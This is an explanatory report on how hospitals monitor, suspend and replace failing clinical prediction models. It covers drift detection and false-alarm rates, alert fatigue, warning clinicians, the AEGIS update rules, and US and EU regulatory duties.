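If decisions identified 80% of bad outcomes in one group and 70% in the other, with false positive rates of 20% and 24%, the result would be half of each gap added together, or 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. Brown and colleagues added up the results for race, age and sex. When the model was better than the clinicians, suppression was at least as fair as the clinicians alone. When the clinicians were better, the clinicians alone were either fairer than suppression or not significantly different from it. Brown and colleagues conclude that the feared harm to particular groups did not occur in their experiments.

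This evidence is encouraging but limited. The measure covers errors in the final decisions, not who received predictions, so the result could be good even if one group lost far more predictions than another. The simulation also assumes that clinicians keep to their original decision when the software suppresses a prediction. Jabbour and colleagues found that real clinicians don't, and the simulation would not show whether the extra missed treatments fell mainly on the groups with the most suppressed predictions.

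Good results for each group also depend on how well a model's uncertainty estimates identify its likely errors. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) compares a new model with an older one called MedFuse. For men, MedFuse had an AUROC of 0.79 overall but only 0.60 on a selective version that accounts for abstention, so its certainty was evidently a poor guide to which predictions to keep. The new model scored 0.81 overall and 0.83 on the selective version, with similar gains for women and in all three age groups.

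Setting the same error limit for every group doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a group for which the model makes more errors will then receive fewer predictions, so developers should monitor both the error rate and the prediction rate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also describes the risk that an institution will deliberately use uncertainty as an excuse not to serve certain people. Such misuse would be easier to detect if a hospital published its withheld predictions by group, along with the care those patients received.

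## Who is told that a model is unreliable, and how they respond

An unreliable model affects everyone who uses it, whereas a single withheld prediction leaves only one patient without a score. The first person to notice that the model is unreliable may have no easy way of reaching the other users. At Michigan, nurses noticed the excess of sepsis alerts and had to tell the hospital. A drift detector instead alerts analysts, who then have to decide whether to tell the nurses.

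### How Vanderbilt organises the work

Vanderbilt University Medical Center has built the Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System (VAMOS) to handle warnings that a model is unreliable. Peter Embí, who leads the work, coined "algorithmovigilance" by analogy with pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs for harmful effects. In *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance*, Embí (2024) describes VAMOS as a combination of dashboards with procedures for governance, adverse event reporting, monitoring by teams and responding to problems.

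Salwei, Davis and colleagues developed the dashboards in nine design sessions with clinicians, leaders and technical experts, then interviewed eight people about a working version (*Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*, 2025). The design has summaries that expand when clicked and a separate page for each model, so a manager can look over all the models and an analyst can study one. Salwei and colleagues found it hard to support teams spread across the health system that must respond to the same fault.

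According to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*, staff choose metrics for each model and set safety bounds for them. The metrics include accuracy, drift, fairness and how often clinicians respond to the model's alerts. Embí demonstrated the dashboard with Cornelius, Vanderbilt's model for predicting readmissions. If a metric leaves its bounds, staff can investigate the cause, update or pause the model, or notify the teams who use it. Embí wants this to happen in near real time, "rather than waiting for a catastrophe or a serendipitous study", whereas Boston found its broken amiodarone reminder by chance.

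A dashboard can show a problem only after the relevant data arrive. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford's approach, which separates three kinds of monitoring that run at different speeds. System integrity monitoring covers crashes, errors and changes in surrounding software, which staff could see the same day. Performance monitoring covers accuracy, so it often has to wait for outcome labels. Impact monitoring covers whether the system still benefits patients and clinicians, which could take months to measure.

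### Who may suspend a model

Embí does not specify who at Vanderbilt may order a pause, or how soon after a warning. Stanford decides part of this in advance, in monitoring plans that name the metrics, the review dates, the person responsible for acting and the action to take for each system. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a 2026 viewpoint article, recommends writing such a plan before the model goes live and including how staff should escalate problems.

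According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, some organisations give each model three owners: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. The table shows how a warning could travel through a hospital that had both these three owners and a governance committee. The times are illustrative.

| Who | What they see | How soon | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist and IT professional | The metric that left its bounds, its history and the patients affected | Same day for a broken data feed; a month or more for the accuracy of 30-day predictions | Check the data, look for a cause and advise the clinical lead |
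| Clinical lead | Their findings, with examples of wrong predictions | Within hours if patients may be at risk | Suspend the model temporarily |
| Governance committee | The cause, the likely harm and the possible repairs | At its next meeting, or sooner in an emergency | Confirm or lift the suspension and approve a repair |
| Clinicians on the wards | What has changed on their screens and what to do instead | No later than the change itself | Follow the fallback procedure and report problems |

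The clinical lead needs the power to suspend the model because committees meet too rarely. A committee that meets monthly would see a warning about 15 days after it was raised, on average. In that time, a hospital that scores 50 patients a day would receive 750 more doubtful predictions.

Automatic suspension would be faster still, but it would also respond to false alarms. With three-sigma limits and daily checks, it would suspend each model needlessly about once a year. That might be acceptable for a readmission score, but less so for a sepsis model that staff rely on at night, when nobody may be available to investigate. A hospital could reserve automatic suspension for near-certain faults, such as an input that has stopped arriving.

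Feng and colleagues recommend finding the cause of a model's failure with a fishbone diagram, which groups possible causes into branches, such as changes in the patients, the measuring devices or treatment guidelines. They also advise the monitoring team to subscribe to hospital mailing lists so it hears about new policies before they affect a model. They want the team to include people from several departments because no single department has all the necessary expertise. They expect hospitals and vendors to share the work, with hospitals making local adjustments and vendors making larger updates that need data from many sites.

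### Seventy models and six false warnings

Large health systems now have more AI tools than one team can easily check by hand. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* reports that Inova, in Virginia, uses about 70 AI features and adds 12 or more a month. Inova used to track them in spreadsheets and Word documents. Vendors supplied performance reports, but each report covered only one product and was hard to compare with the others.

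Inova now uses a shared monitoring platform from Signal 1. The two organisations developed standard sets of measures that, according to Inova's chief data and AI officer, cover about 95% of what a typical application needs. Adding tools to the monitoring module took roughly six to eight weeks. At its current rate, Inova would acquire another 17 to 22 features in that time.

Mount Sinai, in New York, has more than 100 AI applications in use, about a third of them developed in-house. Its independent assurance lab tests higher-risk tools before they go live, makes recommendations to the governance team and monitors the tools afterwards. This separates the people who judge a tool from those who built or bought it. The lab is testing the same platform on four technologies to see whether it saves work without lowering standards.

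Inova's 70 features include voice tools and automated message replies as well as predictive models. But suppose a hospital had 70 predictive models and checked one metric for each every day, with three-sigma limits. Even if nothing changed, the expected number of false warnings in 30 days would be

70 × 30 × 0.0027 ≈ 5.7

or about six. With five metrics per model, it would be about 28. If the hospital stayed with one metric but added 12 models a month, it would have 214 models after a year and about 17 false warnings a month. If the daily checks used overlapping data, as in Toronto, the false warnings would tend to come in runs, and there would be fewer separate incidents to investigate.

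If each of the 70 models failed once every five years and the detector caught every failure, about 1.2 warnings a month would be real. That is only about one warning in six, similar to the proportion in Oregon, where four of 21 anomalies were confirmed malfunctions.

Widening the limits to 3.5 standard deviations would reduce the false warnings to about one a month. The added delay in detecting a large fault would be modest. If a fault moved the metric by three standard deviations, the chart would signal after an average of just over three days instead of two. Smaller faults would take much longer to detect.

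### The case for sparing clinicians

These numbers are the main reason to send technical signals to analysts first, as Vanderbilt University Medical Center intends to do with its calibration detector. A nurse can do little with the news that a calibration curve has moved. Clinicians also already receive many alerts, which can cause alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore or dismiss alerts after receiving too many, or too many irrelevant ones.

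In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. From January 2010 to June 2013, the clinicians received roughly 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders. Overall, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts.

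Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (95% interval 18% to 40%), after adjustment for factors such as how many illnesses patients had. If one clinician accepts 20% of reminders, a similar clinician who gets one more per visit would accept about 14%, and one who gets two more would accept about 10%. The acceptance rate was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

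The number of patients or visits made no clear difference. Ancker and colleagues also followed six new reminders and found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to them. But they cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. It is therefore unclear how quickly people tire of a single message.

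The study compares different clinicians, so it doesn't prove that adding a reminder would lower one person's acceptance rate. Clinicians who received more drug alerts also accepted more reminders, which fits poorly with the idea of overload. Dismissing an alert is often the right decision. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a working definition of alert fatigue. They recommend measuring it as a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. Hospitals could apply this measure to model warnings. If staff used the backup checklist for 80% of patients during the first suspension but only 50% during the fifth, the warnings would probably be losing their effect.

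The false-alarm rate of model warnings is a stronger reason to spare clinicians from them than their volume. About five in six warnings would be false, and doctors who learned this might reasonably ignore the true ones too. But a doctor who uses five of the 70 models would see only about five false warnings a year, compared with the 4,000 or more reminders a year that clinicians in Ancker's study typically received.

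### What happens when nobody tells them

The argument for telling clinicians that a model is unreliable is that they are poor at correcting for its faults on their own. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* summarises an experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023, in which Sarah Jabbour and others at the university tested this. In the experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

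Each clinician first judged two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from an ordinary model, and for the other three, from one the researchers had made systematically biased. Half the clinicians also saw an image-based explanation of each prediction. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI.

| What clinicians saw | Change with the ordinary model | Change with the biased model |
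|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 points | −11.3 points |
| Prediction and explanation | +4.4 points | −9.1 points |

Without explanations, the biased model did 11.3 points of harm, about four times the ordinary model's benefit of 2.9 points. At those rates, a hospital would do better with no model if its model were biased for more than about a fifth of its patients (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20). Explanations reduced the harm by 2.3 points, but this could easily be chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). According to Jabbour, the problem is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to show.

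A person who sees only three biased predictions has little chance to spot a pattern. Staff who use a model every day may do better, as the Michigan nurses did, but those nurses noticed a large rise in alerts. A model that was wrong about particular patients while alerting at its usual rate would be much harder to catch.

Explanations have had limited success elsewhere too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. In another study, of 118 non-experts, one kind of explanation increased understanding, trust and satisfaction more than two others. More trust is useful only if the model is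 reliable, and a hospital with a failing model needs its clinicians to trust it less.

None of these experiments tested a warning that the model was unreliable. The 2025 experiment in which a model deferred to clinicians comes closer, because participants knew that the prediction was missing. They still missed more necessary treatment than clinicians without AI, so telling people that the software has given no prediction may not return them to how they worked before they had the software.

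An unconfirmed signal that a model is failing should go to analysts, because clinicians can't act on it and it is probably false. Once the hospital removes or changes a score, clinicians need to know, because they no longer have an aid they are used to and may read the absence of alerts as reassurance.

Deciding what to tell clinicians is difficult when a model stays on while analysts investigate a serious warning about it. If a notice says only that the score "may be unreliable", clinicians still see the score but have no way to correct it. If the fault is specific, such as overestimated risk in patients on dialysis, the hospital can tell staff to disregard the score for those patients, or hide it for them. If nobody yet knows which predictions are wrong and a mistake could seriously harm a patient, suspending the model is usually the clearer choice.

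### Four ways to reach the ward

A hospital can interrupt clinicians with a message, put a banner beside the score, send everyone a notice or remove the score. Studies comparing all four are hard to find, so the choice rests mainly on evidence about alerts and on how each method works.

| Route | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting message that clinicians must close | Reaches people at the moment of a decision and records who has seen it | Delays urgent work, and repeats with every chart unless the software limits it |
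| Banner beside the score | Stays visible and explains the gap without stopping anyone's work | Easy to overlook after a few days; useless where clinicians see only alerts and no score |
| Broadcast by email, text message or staff briefing | Can explain the reason and the backup plan, and reaches people before their shift | Agency staff and people on leave may miss it, and others may forget it by the time they see a patient |
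| Silent removal | Stops bad advice immediately and adds no messages | Clinicians may not notice, or may read an empty screen as low risk |

Removing a model without telling staff is hardest to defend when the software, like San Diego's, shows an alert only for high-risk patients, because a nurse may see no change on the screen when the model is removed. It makes more sense for a tool that few people use or a score that staff never relied on. Even then, someone should tell any staff who did use it.

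Interrupting messages suit sudden changes that could cause serious harm, but each clinician should need to close the message only once. A doctor who opens 40 charts in a shift would otherwise dismiss it 40 times, and Ancker's results suggest that such repetition makes people less likely to respond. For a sepsis model, a sensible combination would be one interrupting message for each clinician, a banner that stays until the model is back in use, and a mention at every shift handover. A readmission score that affects only follow-up appointments may need no more than the banner and an email to discharge staff.

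The other products in these cases alert the user more directly. Dosing software can show the prescriber a message that the model fits poorly, and an insulin pump can prompt its wearer to do a blood test. Either recipient can check the problem at once.

The wording of a warning matters as much as how it is sent. "Calibration drift detected in sepsis model" is accurate, but a nurse who reads it won't know what to do. A more useful message would be: "Sepsis alerts are off from 2 pm today. You will not get an alert, even if a patient is getting worse. Screen every patient with the ward checklist at the start of each shift." The message should also include a number to call and the time of the next update.

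The missed treatment in the deferral experiment is a reason for a warning to include a task. With a sepsis checklist, for example, the nurse doesn't have to remember to look for sepsis. The hospital also needs to announce when the model is working again. Otherwise, some staff will keep distrusting it and others will start trusting it too early.

### How many hospitals monitor their models

A hospital that doesn't monitor its models has no warning to pass on. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that in 2024, 58.1% of hospitals using machine learning evaluated and monitored it after introducing it. The share of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that evaluated them for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%.

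The monitoring figure probably makes hospitals' oversight look better than it is. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes a national survey that asks respondents to estimate what proportion of their predictive AI the hospital has evaluated on its own data, including through monitoring after launch. A hospital that looks at a yearly report could presumably give the same answer as one with daily checks and a team to act on them. The answer also doesn't show whether anyone tells clinicians when a model is unreliable.

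Figures for predictive models leave out generative AI, a growing part of the software. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* bases its main finding, stated in the title, on the 2025 American Hospital Association survey, which 2,351 hospitals answered. Generative outputs such as drafted messages and patient record summaries have no simple outcome label, so the residual tests that work for risk scores do not carry over directly. Stanford's framework covers both predictive and generative AI.

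For a more recent but much smaller study, UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, and the company KLAS Research interviewed 27 US healthcare leaders in May and June 2026, according to TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*. Of the organisations that had adopted AI from outside suppliers, 92% evaluated it, but only 44% of leaders had a dedicated environment for testing it. Even if the 27 leaders had been chosen at random, the true value of that second figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 65%. The leaders also used "validation" differently, some to mean checking that a tool fitted into the working day, and others to include accuracy and drift over time. The report therefore shows that testing is common, but not how many organisations continue it after launch.

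Vendors often leave monitoring to hospitals. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. Radiology accounts for about 76% of AI devices authorised by the FDA. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these systems operate with limited means of checking their performance.

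Hospitals that want to improve their monitoring have few tested examples to follow. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, found 39 publications that described specific monitoring methods. Only nine reported testing or using them in clinical practice, and a third were simulations. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* is a practical account from the Mayo Clinic, which has used its Control Tower model since 2018. It treats the choice of monitoring algorithm as only one problem in a longer series.

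Vanderbilt has made VAMOS open source, and the health systems listed in its collaborative include UCSF, Mass General Brigham and Oregon Health and Science University. Embí hopes that members will eventually share warnings. A hospital with more Hispanic patients, for example, might notice a fault in a shared model before Vanderbilt had enough such patients to detect it. Small hospitals would probably benefit most, but they would still need someone to read the warnings and act on them. According to IHI, most health systems do not yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring.

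## Rules for stopping or replacing a failing model

When a warning about a model turns out to be correct, someone has to decide whether to keep the model, replace it with a new version or switch it off. *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025), which reports on discussions at a research symposium, notes that few standard protocols exist for managing models over their lifetimes, including deciding when to retire them.

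AEGIS, from the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, is an attempt to set numerical rules for stopping or replacing a failing model. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues describe the rules in a March 2026 preprint, *AEGIS*, and test them on a sepsis model and a brain tumour model. According to Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a Greek news report, *npj Digital Medicine* published the study on 13 October 2026.

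### Four decisions and a separate alarm

Each time new data arrive, the developers retrain the model and test the new version on a fixed group of patients, the "golden" set, which they never use for training. The result leads to one of four decisions. The rules for the sepsis model were:

| Decision on the new version | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity is below 65% |
| Refer for clinical review | Sensitivity is below 66%, specificity is below 60%, or sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved version |
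| Approve with closer monitoring | Between 30% and 70% of the 34 monitored inputs have changed, or there is a concern about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above applies |

The software checks the rules in order and stops at the first one that applies. An input counts as changed if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds a difference at a significance threshold corrected for 34 tests.

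A separate alarm covers the version already in use, which the developers test on the newest patients. It goes off if sensitivity falls below 65%, if sensitivity is more than a set margin (2 to 3 points) below that version's result on the golden set, or if more than 90% of the inputs have changed. The alarm can accompany any of the four decisions. "Approve" with an alarm is a reason to switch to the new version quickly. "Reject" with an alarm is the most serious result, because neither version is fit to use.

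The thresholds leave a gap between closer monitoring and the alarm. If 27 of the 34 inputs (79%) changed, the new version would fall in that gap and be approved without conditions, although it would require monitoring if only half the inputs had changed.

### Eleven versions of a sepsis model

The sepsis test used 20,336 intensive care patients from one hospital, with 4,067 of them in the golden set. The team added real data for the first few versions, then added mixed or corrupted data designed to trigger each decision.

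| Version | Data added | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First 8,134 patients | 72.3% | 93.3% | 0.922 | Approve |
| 1–5 | About 1,626 patients each time | 74.2–75.3% | 92.6–93.2% | 0.922–0.924 | Approve |
| 6 | Patients from two hospitals, half from each | 80.9% | 88.1% | 0.922 | Approve with monitoring |
| 7 | 3,000 normal records | 70.2% | 95.0% | 0.922 | Clinical review |
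| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 69.7% | 95.6% | 0.920 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | 3,000 normal records | 82.4% | 85.6% | 0.919 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 records with false labels and noisy values | 42.8% | 99.9% | 0.912 | Reject, with alarm |

The decision on version 8 appears to break the rules. Version 7 went to clinical review because its sensitivity was 2.1 points below version 0's. Version 8's sensitivity was 2.6 points below, so it should have gone to review as well, but Afdideh and colleagues report that it passed every check.

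The margins also amount to very few patients. If 8.8% of the golden set had sepsis, as in the first training group, it contained about 360 septic patients. The tolerance of 1.5 points would then equal about five patients, and a difference of only about four would separate a rejection from a clinical review. Sensitivity depends only on the patients who have sepsis, so this test set is small enough to need confidence intervals. Afdideh and colleagues recommend them for samples below about 500 but consider fixed thresholds suitable for a test set of 4,067.

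Version 10 missed more than half of the sepsis cases but still ranked patients almost as well as version 0. Its main fault was probably that the false labels had set the alert threshold too high, and lowering it might have repaired much of the damage. Rejecting version 10 was still right, but rejection only stops a bad version, and someone still has to work out how to repair it.

Rejection also left the bad data in the training pool. The simulation added every batch to the pool regardless of the decision, so the 25,000 corrupted records would have made up about half of the training data for any later version. This result shows the importance of the quality checks and expert review of labels that AEGIS calls for before data enter the pool.

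### When a fixed test set blocks a good update

The brain tumour test used real changes in the data. The model outlines tumours on scans taken after treatment and is scored from 0 to 1 on how much its outline overlaps with an expert's. The golden set had 200 patients, and the minimum score was 0.676.

The first two versions failed the rules and the next five passed. From version 7 onwards, the team also trained the model on scans taken before surgery. Version 7 had the highest score on the golden set, 0.742. The next five versions scored between 0.698 and 0.723, which was above the minimum, but they failed the rules because they scored lower than version 7. Meanwhile, the score on each new batch of pre-surgery scans rose from 0.892 for version 7 to 0.931 for version 11.

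This is the right decision if the hospital uses the model only after treatment, since the updates made it worse for those patients, but less clearly so if many of the patients now have scans before surgery. Concept drift would make the problem worse. A COVID-19 model retrained after vaccination would probably do badly on a golden set collected before vaccination, so the rules could reject an update that patients needed. The developers would have to replace the golden set, but a manufacturer could choose a new one that makes a poor model look good.

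The alarm was less convincing in this test. It compared the scores of successive new versions on successive batches, so it did not directly check the version in use. For version 9, it went off because the score fell from 0.910 to 0.900, a drop well within chance variation for batches of 200 scans.

### What AEGIS leaves to people

Afdideh and colleagues describe both tests as a proof of concept and all the thresholds as illustrative. The sepsis model used data from each patient's whole stay in intensive care, so its results don't show whether it could predict sepsis early. A manufacturer would have to set its own thresholds through a formal risk analysis and choose which of the four decisions to use. The brain tumour test used only approval and rejection, because the team saw little value in a halfway state for planning treatment.

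People also have to do the clinical reviews and decide what an alarm means. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact, which would help separate a harmless change of scanner from a dangerous one. AEGIS does not switch off the current model, provide a fail-safe mode or specify who should warn clinicians. Newsbeast describes AEGIS as a decision aid, with manufacturers and regulators still responsible for approval.

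Frequent retraining is also unusual. Farhad Abtahi, the study's corresponding author, told Newsbeast that most medical AI devices are "locked" after approval and do not learn from new data. For these products, the alarm would matter more than the four decisions because there may be no new version to switch to.

### United States: permission to change a model

US rules depend on whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support that meets four conditions:

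- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It makes recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

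A reminder to vaccinate patients without a spleen would probably be exempt from FDA device regulation, because a doctor can see the reason for it. A model that reads chest X-rays is a device because it analyses images. A sepsis score is harder to classify, since a nurse who gets an alert can't easily review how the model weighed dozens of inputs. The FDA doesn't require anyone to monitor exempt software for faults, even though simple reminders in Boston stayed broken for more than two years.

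A device maker normally needs the FDA's agreement before making a significant change, but it can get that agreement in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Afdideh and colleagues explain that the plan describes the future changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and what effect they may have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes within it need no new submission. For example, a plan might let a company recalibrate a risk score every quarter as long as the score's sensitivity stays above a set minimum.

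These optional plans make it easier to replace a failing model, but they don't oblige anyone to stop using it. The FDA's adverse event reporting system does little to make up for this. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and others of 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023, which found that drift can't be reported because it is not an adverse event. A slow loss of calibration across thousands of patients would therefore not lead to a report, though harm to one patient from a bad prediction could.

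In its 2025 guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA expects makers to monitor performance and check for bias throughout a product's life, according to *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed governance framework. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* describes ten principles of good machine learning practice that the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators agreed on in 2021. The principles cover performance monitoring. Neither they nor FDA guidance is legally binding.

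In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, including how to detect drift. The request imposed no new requirements, and it is unclear what the agency has done with the comments.

### European Union: a duty to suspend, from 2028

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on both the maker (the "provider") and the hospital (the "deployer"). The maker of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can notice anomalies, disregard its output and stop it safely. The maker must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and backup or fail-safe plans are one way to do this under the Act. It must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use.

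A hospital must monitor the system according to the maker's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system may put people's health or safety at risk, it must suspend use and inform the maker or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Under this rule, if Michigan had thought its sepsis alerts were dangerous, it would have had to pause them and tell Epic and the authorities, which might have warned other hospitals sooner.

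Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that medical AI is usually high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by an independent body. The duties for high-risk AI do not bind such devices yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists medical devices in the second group, so the August 2028 date applies to most of the software in these cases.

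The rules could change again before then. The device industry did not get the exemption it wanted from direct application of the AI Act, but Legal 500 notes that the European Commission may now limit requirements that overlap with existing device law. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the primary framework.

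The AI Act's high-risk duties generally apply to a system that was on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A model that nobody updates could therefore remain exempt while it slowly becomes less accurate. A separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities.

EU device law already sets some rules that apply to failing models. It requires makers to monitor their products after sale and to reduce the risks from a single fault in software. A maker that corrects a device to prevent a serious incident must send users a safety notice. The rule on faults doesn't fit drift well, because a drifting model may be working as designed.

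### Monitoring, fail-safe modes and warnings

US hospitals also have guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits them, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and companies. *ClinGuard* describes their 2025 guidance, *Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, as a checklist of seven elements. These include ongoing quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, and staff training. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose accreditation for ignoring it.

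| Rules | Must someone monitor for drift? | Must there be a fail-safe mode? | Must someone tell clinicians? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | No | No | No, but they must be able to review the basis for a recommendation |
| FDA device guidance and change control plans | Recommended; an authorised plan can require specific checks | No general requirement | Labelling should describe updates; no general duty to warn of suspected drift |
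| EU AI Act, from August 2028 for devices | Yes, mainly the maker | People must be able to stop the system safely; a backup plan is optional | The hospital must tell the maker and the authority; no explicit duty to tell every user |
| EU device law, now | The maker must monitor performance | The maker must reduce risks from a single fault | Yes, when the maker corrects a device to prevent a serious incident |
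| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Recommended | Not one of the seven elements | Training recommended |

These texts cover monitoring the most and warning clinicians the least. A European hospital could suspend a sepsis model and inform the maker and the authority, yet leave the night nurse unaware that the alerts have stopped. The duty to provide human oversight arguably includes telling users, but an explicit duty would be clearer. Standards for closed-loop devices such as insulin pumps cover fail-safe modes in more detail.

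### Dividing the work between maker and hospital

The main objection to these duties is that many hospitals lack the data and staff to carry them out. A hospital that scores 100 patients a month, each at 10% risk, needs about 900 patients, or nine months of data, to detect a 30% excess of complications. If the same fault affected 50 such hospitals, the model's maker could detect the excess in less than a week by pooling their data.

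The EU's duty to suspend has a related weakness, because it begins only when a hospital has reason to suspect a risk. A hospital that barely checks its results will rarely have such a reason. The maker's instructions determine how closely the hospital has to check, so a maker could write demanding instructions that few hospitals can follow, or vague ones that lead hospitals to detect very little.

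These are good arguments for having makers do most of the monitoring. Makers also know what data they trained the model on, and one repair can serve every customer. But they have a conflict of interest, and they depend on hospitals for outcome labels. They may also miss local faults. If the 30% excess occurred in only one of the 50 hospitals, it would add about three events a month to an expected total of 500, too few to notice. The maker would have to check each hospital separately, and would then face the same nine-month wait as the hospital.

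ArentFox Schiff argues that regulating a product over its whole life creates barriers for new companies and concentrates the market. A large vendor can spread the cost of monitoring over hundreds of hospitals, while a start-up with three customers has little data and the same paperwork. Regulators could reduce this cost by publishing standard tests and data formats, or by requiring less monitoring for low-risk tools.

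A reasonable way to divide the work would be for the maker to supply the drift detector, the alarm limits and a tested fail-safe mode, and to warn every customer when one of them finds a fault. The hospital would supply outcome data, report local changes such as a new laboratory test, and inform its own staff. The hospital also needs the power to stop the model without waiting for the maker, since it is responsible for the patients.

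The division between maker and user doesn't work for models that hospitals build themselves, like many at Stanford and Vanderbilt, because the hospital is both. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts how long patients will stay. Its governance plan named clinical owners who could stop its use if it behaved abnormally or raised safety concerns. Naming such owners costs little, so even a hospital that can't afford a drift detector could do it.
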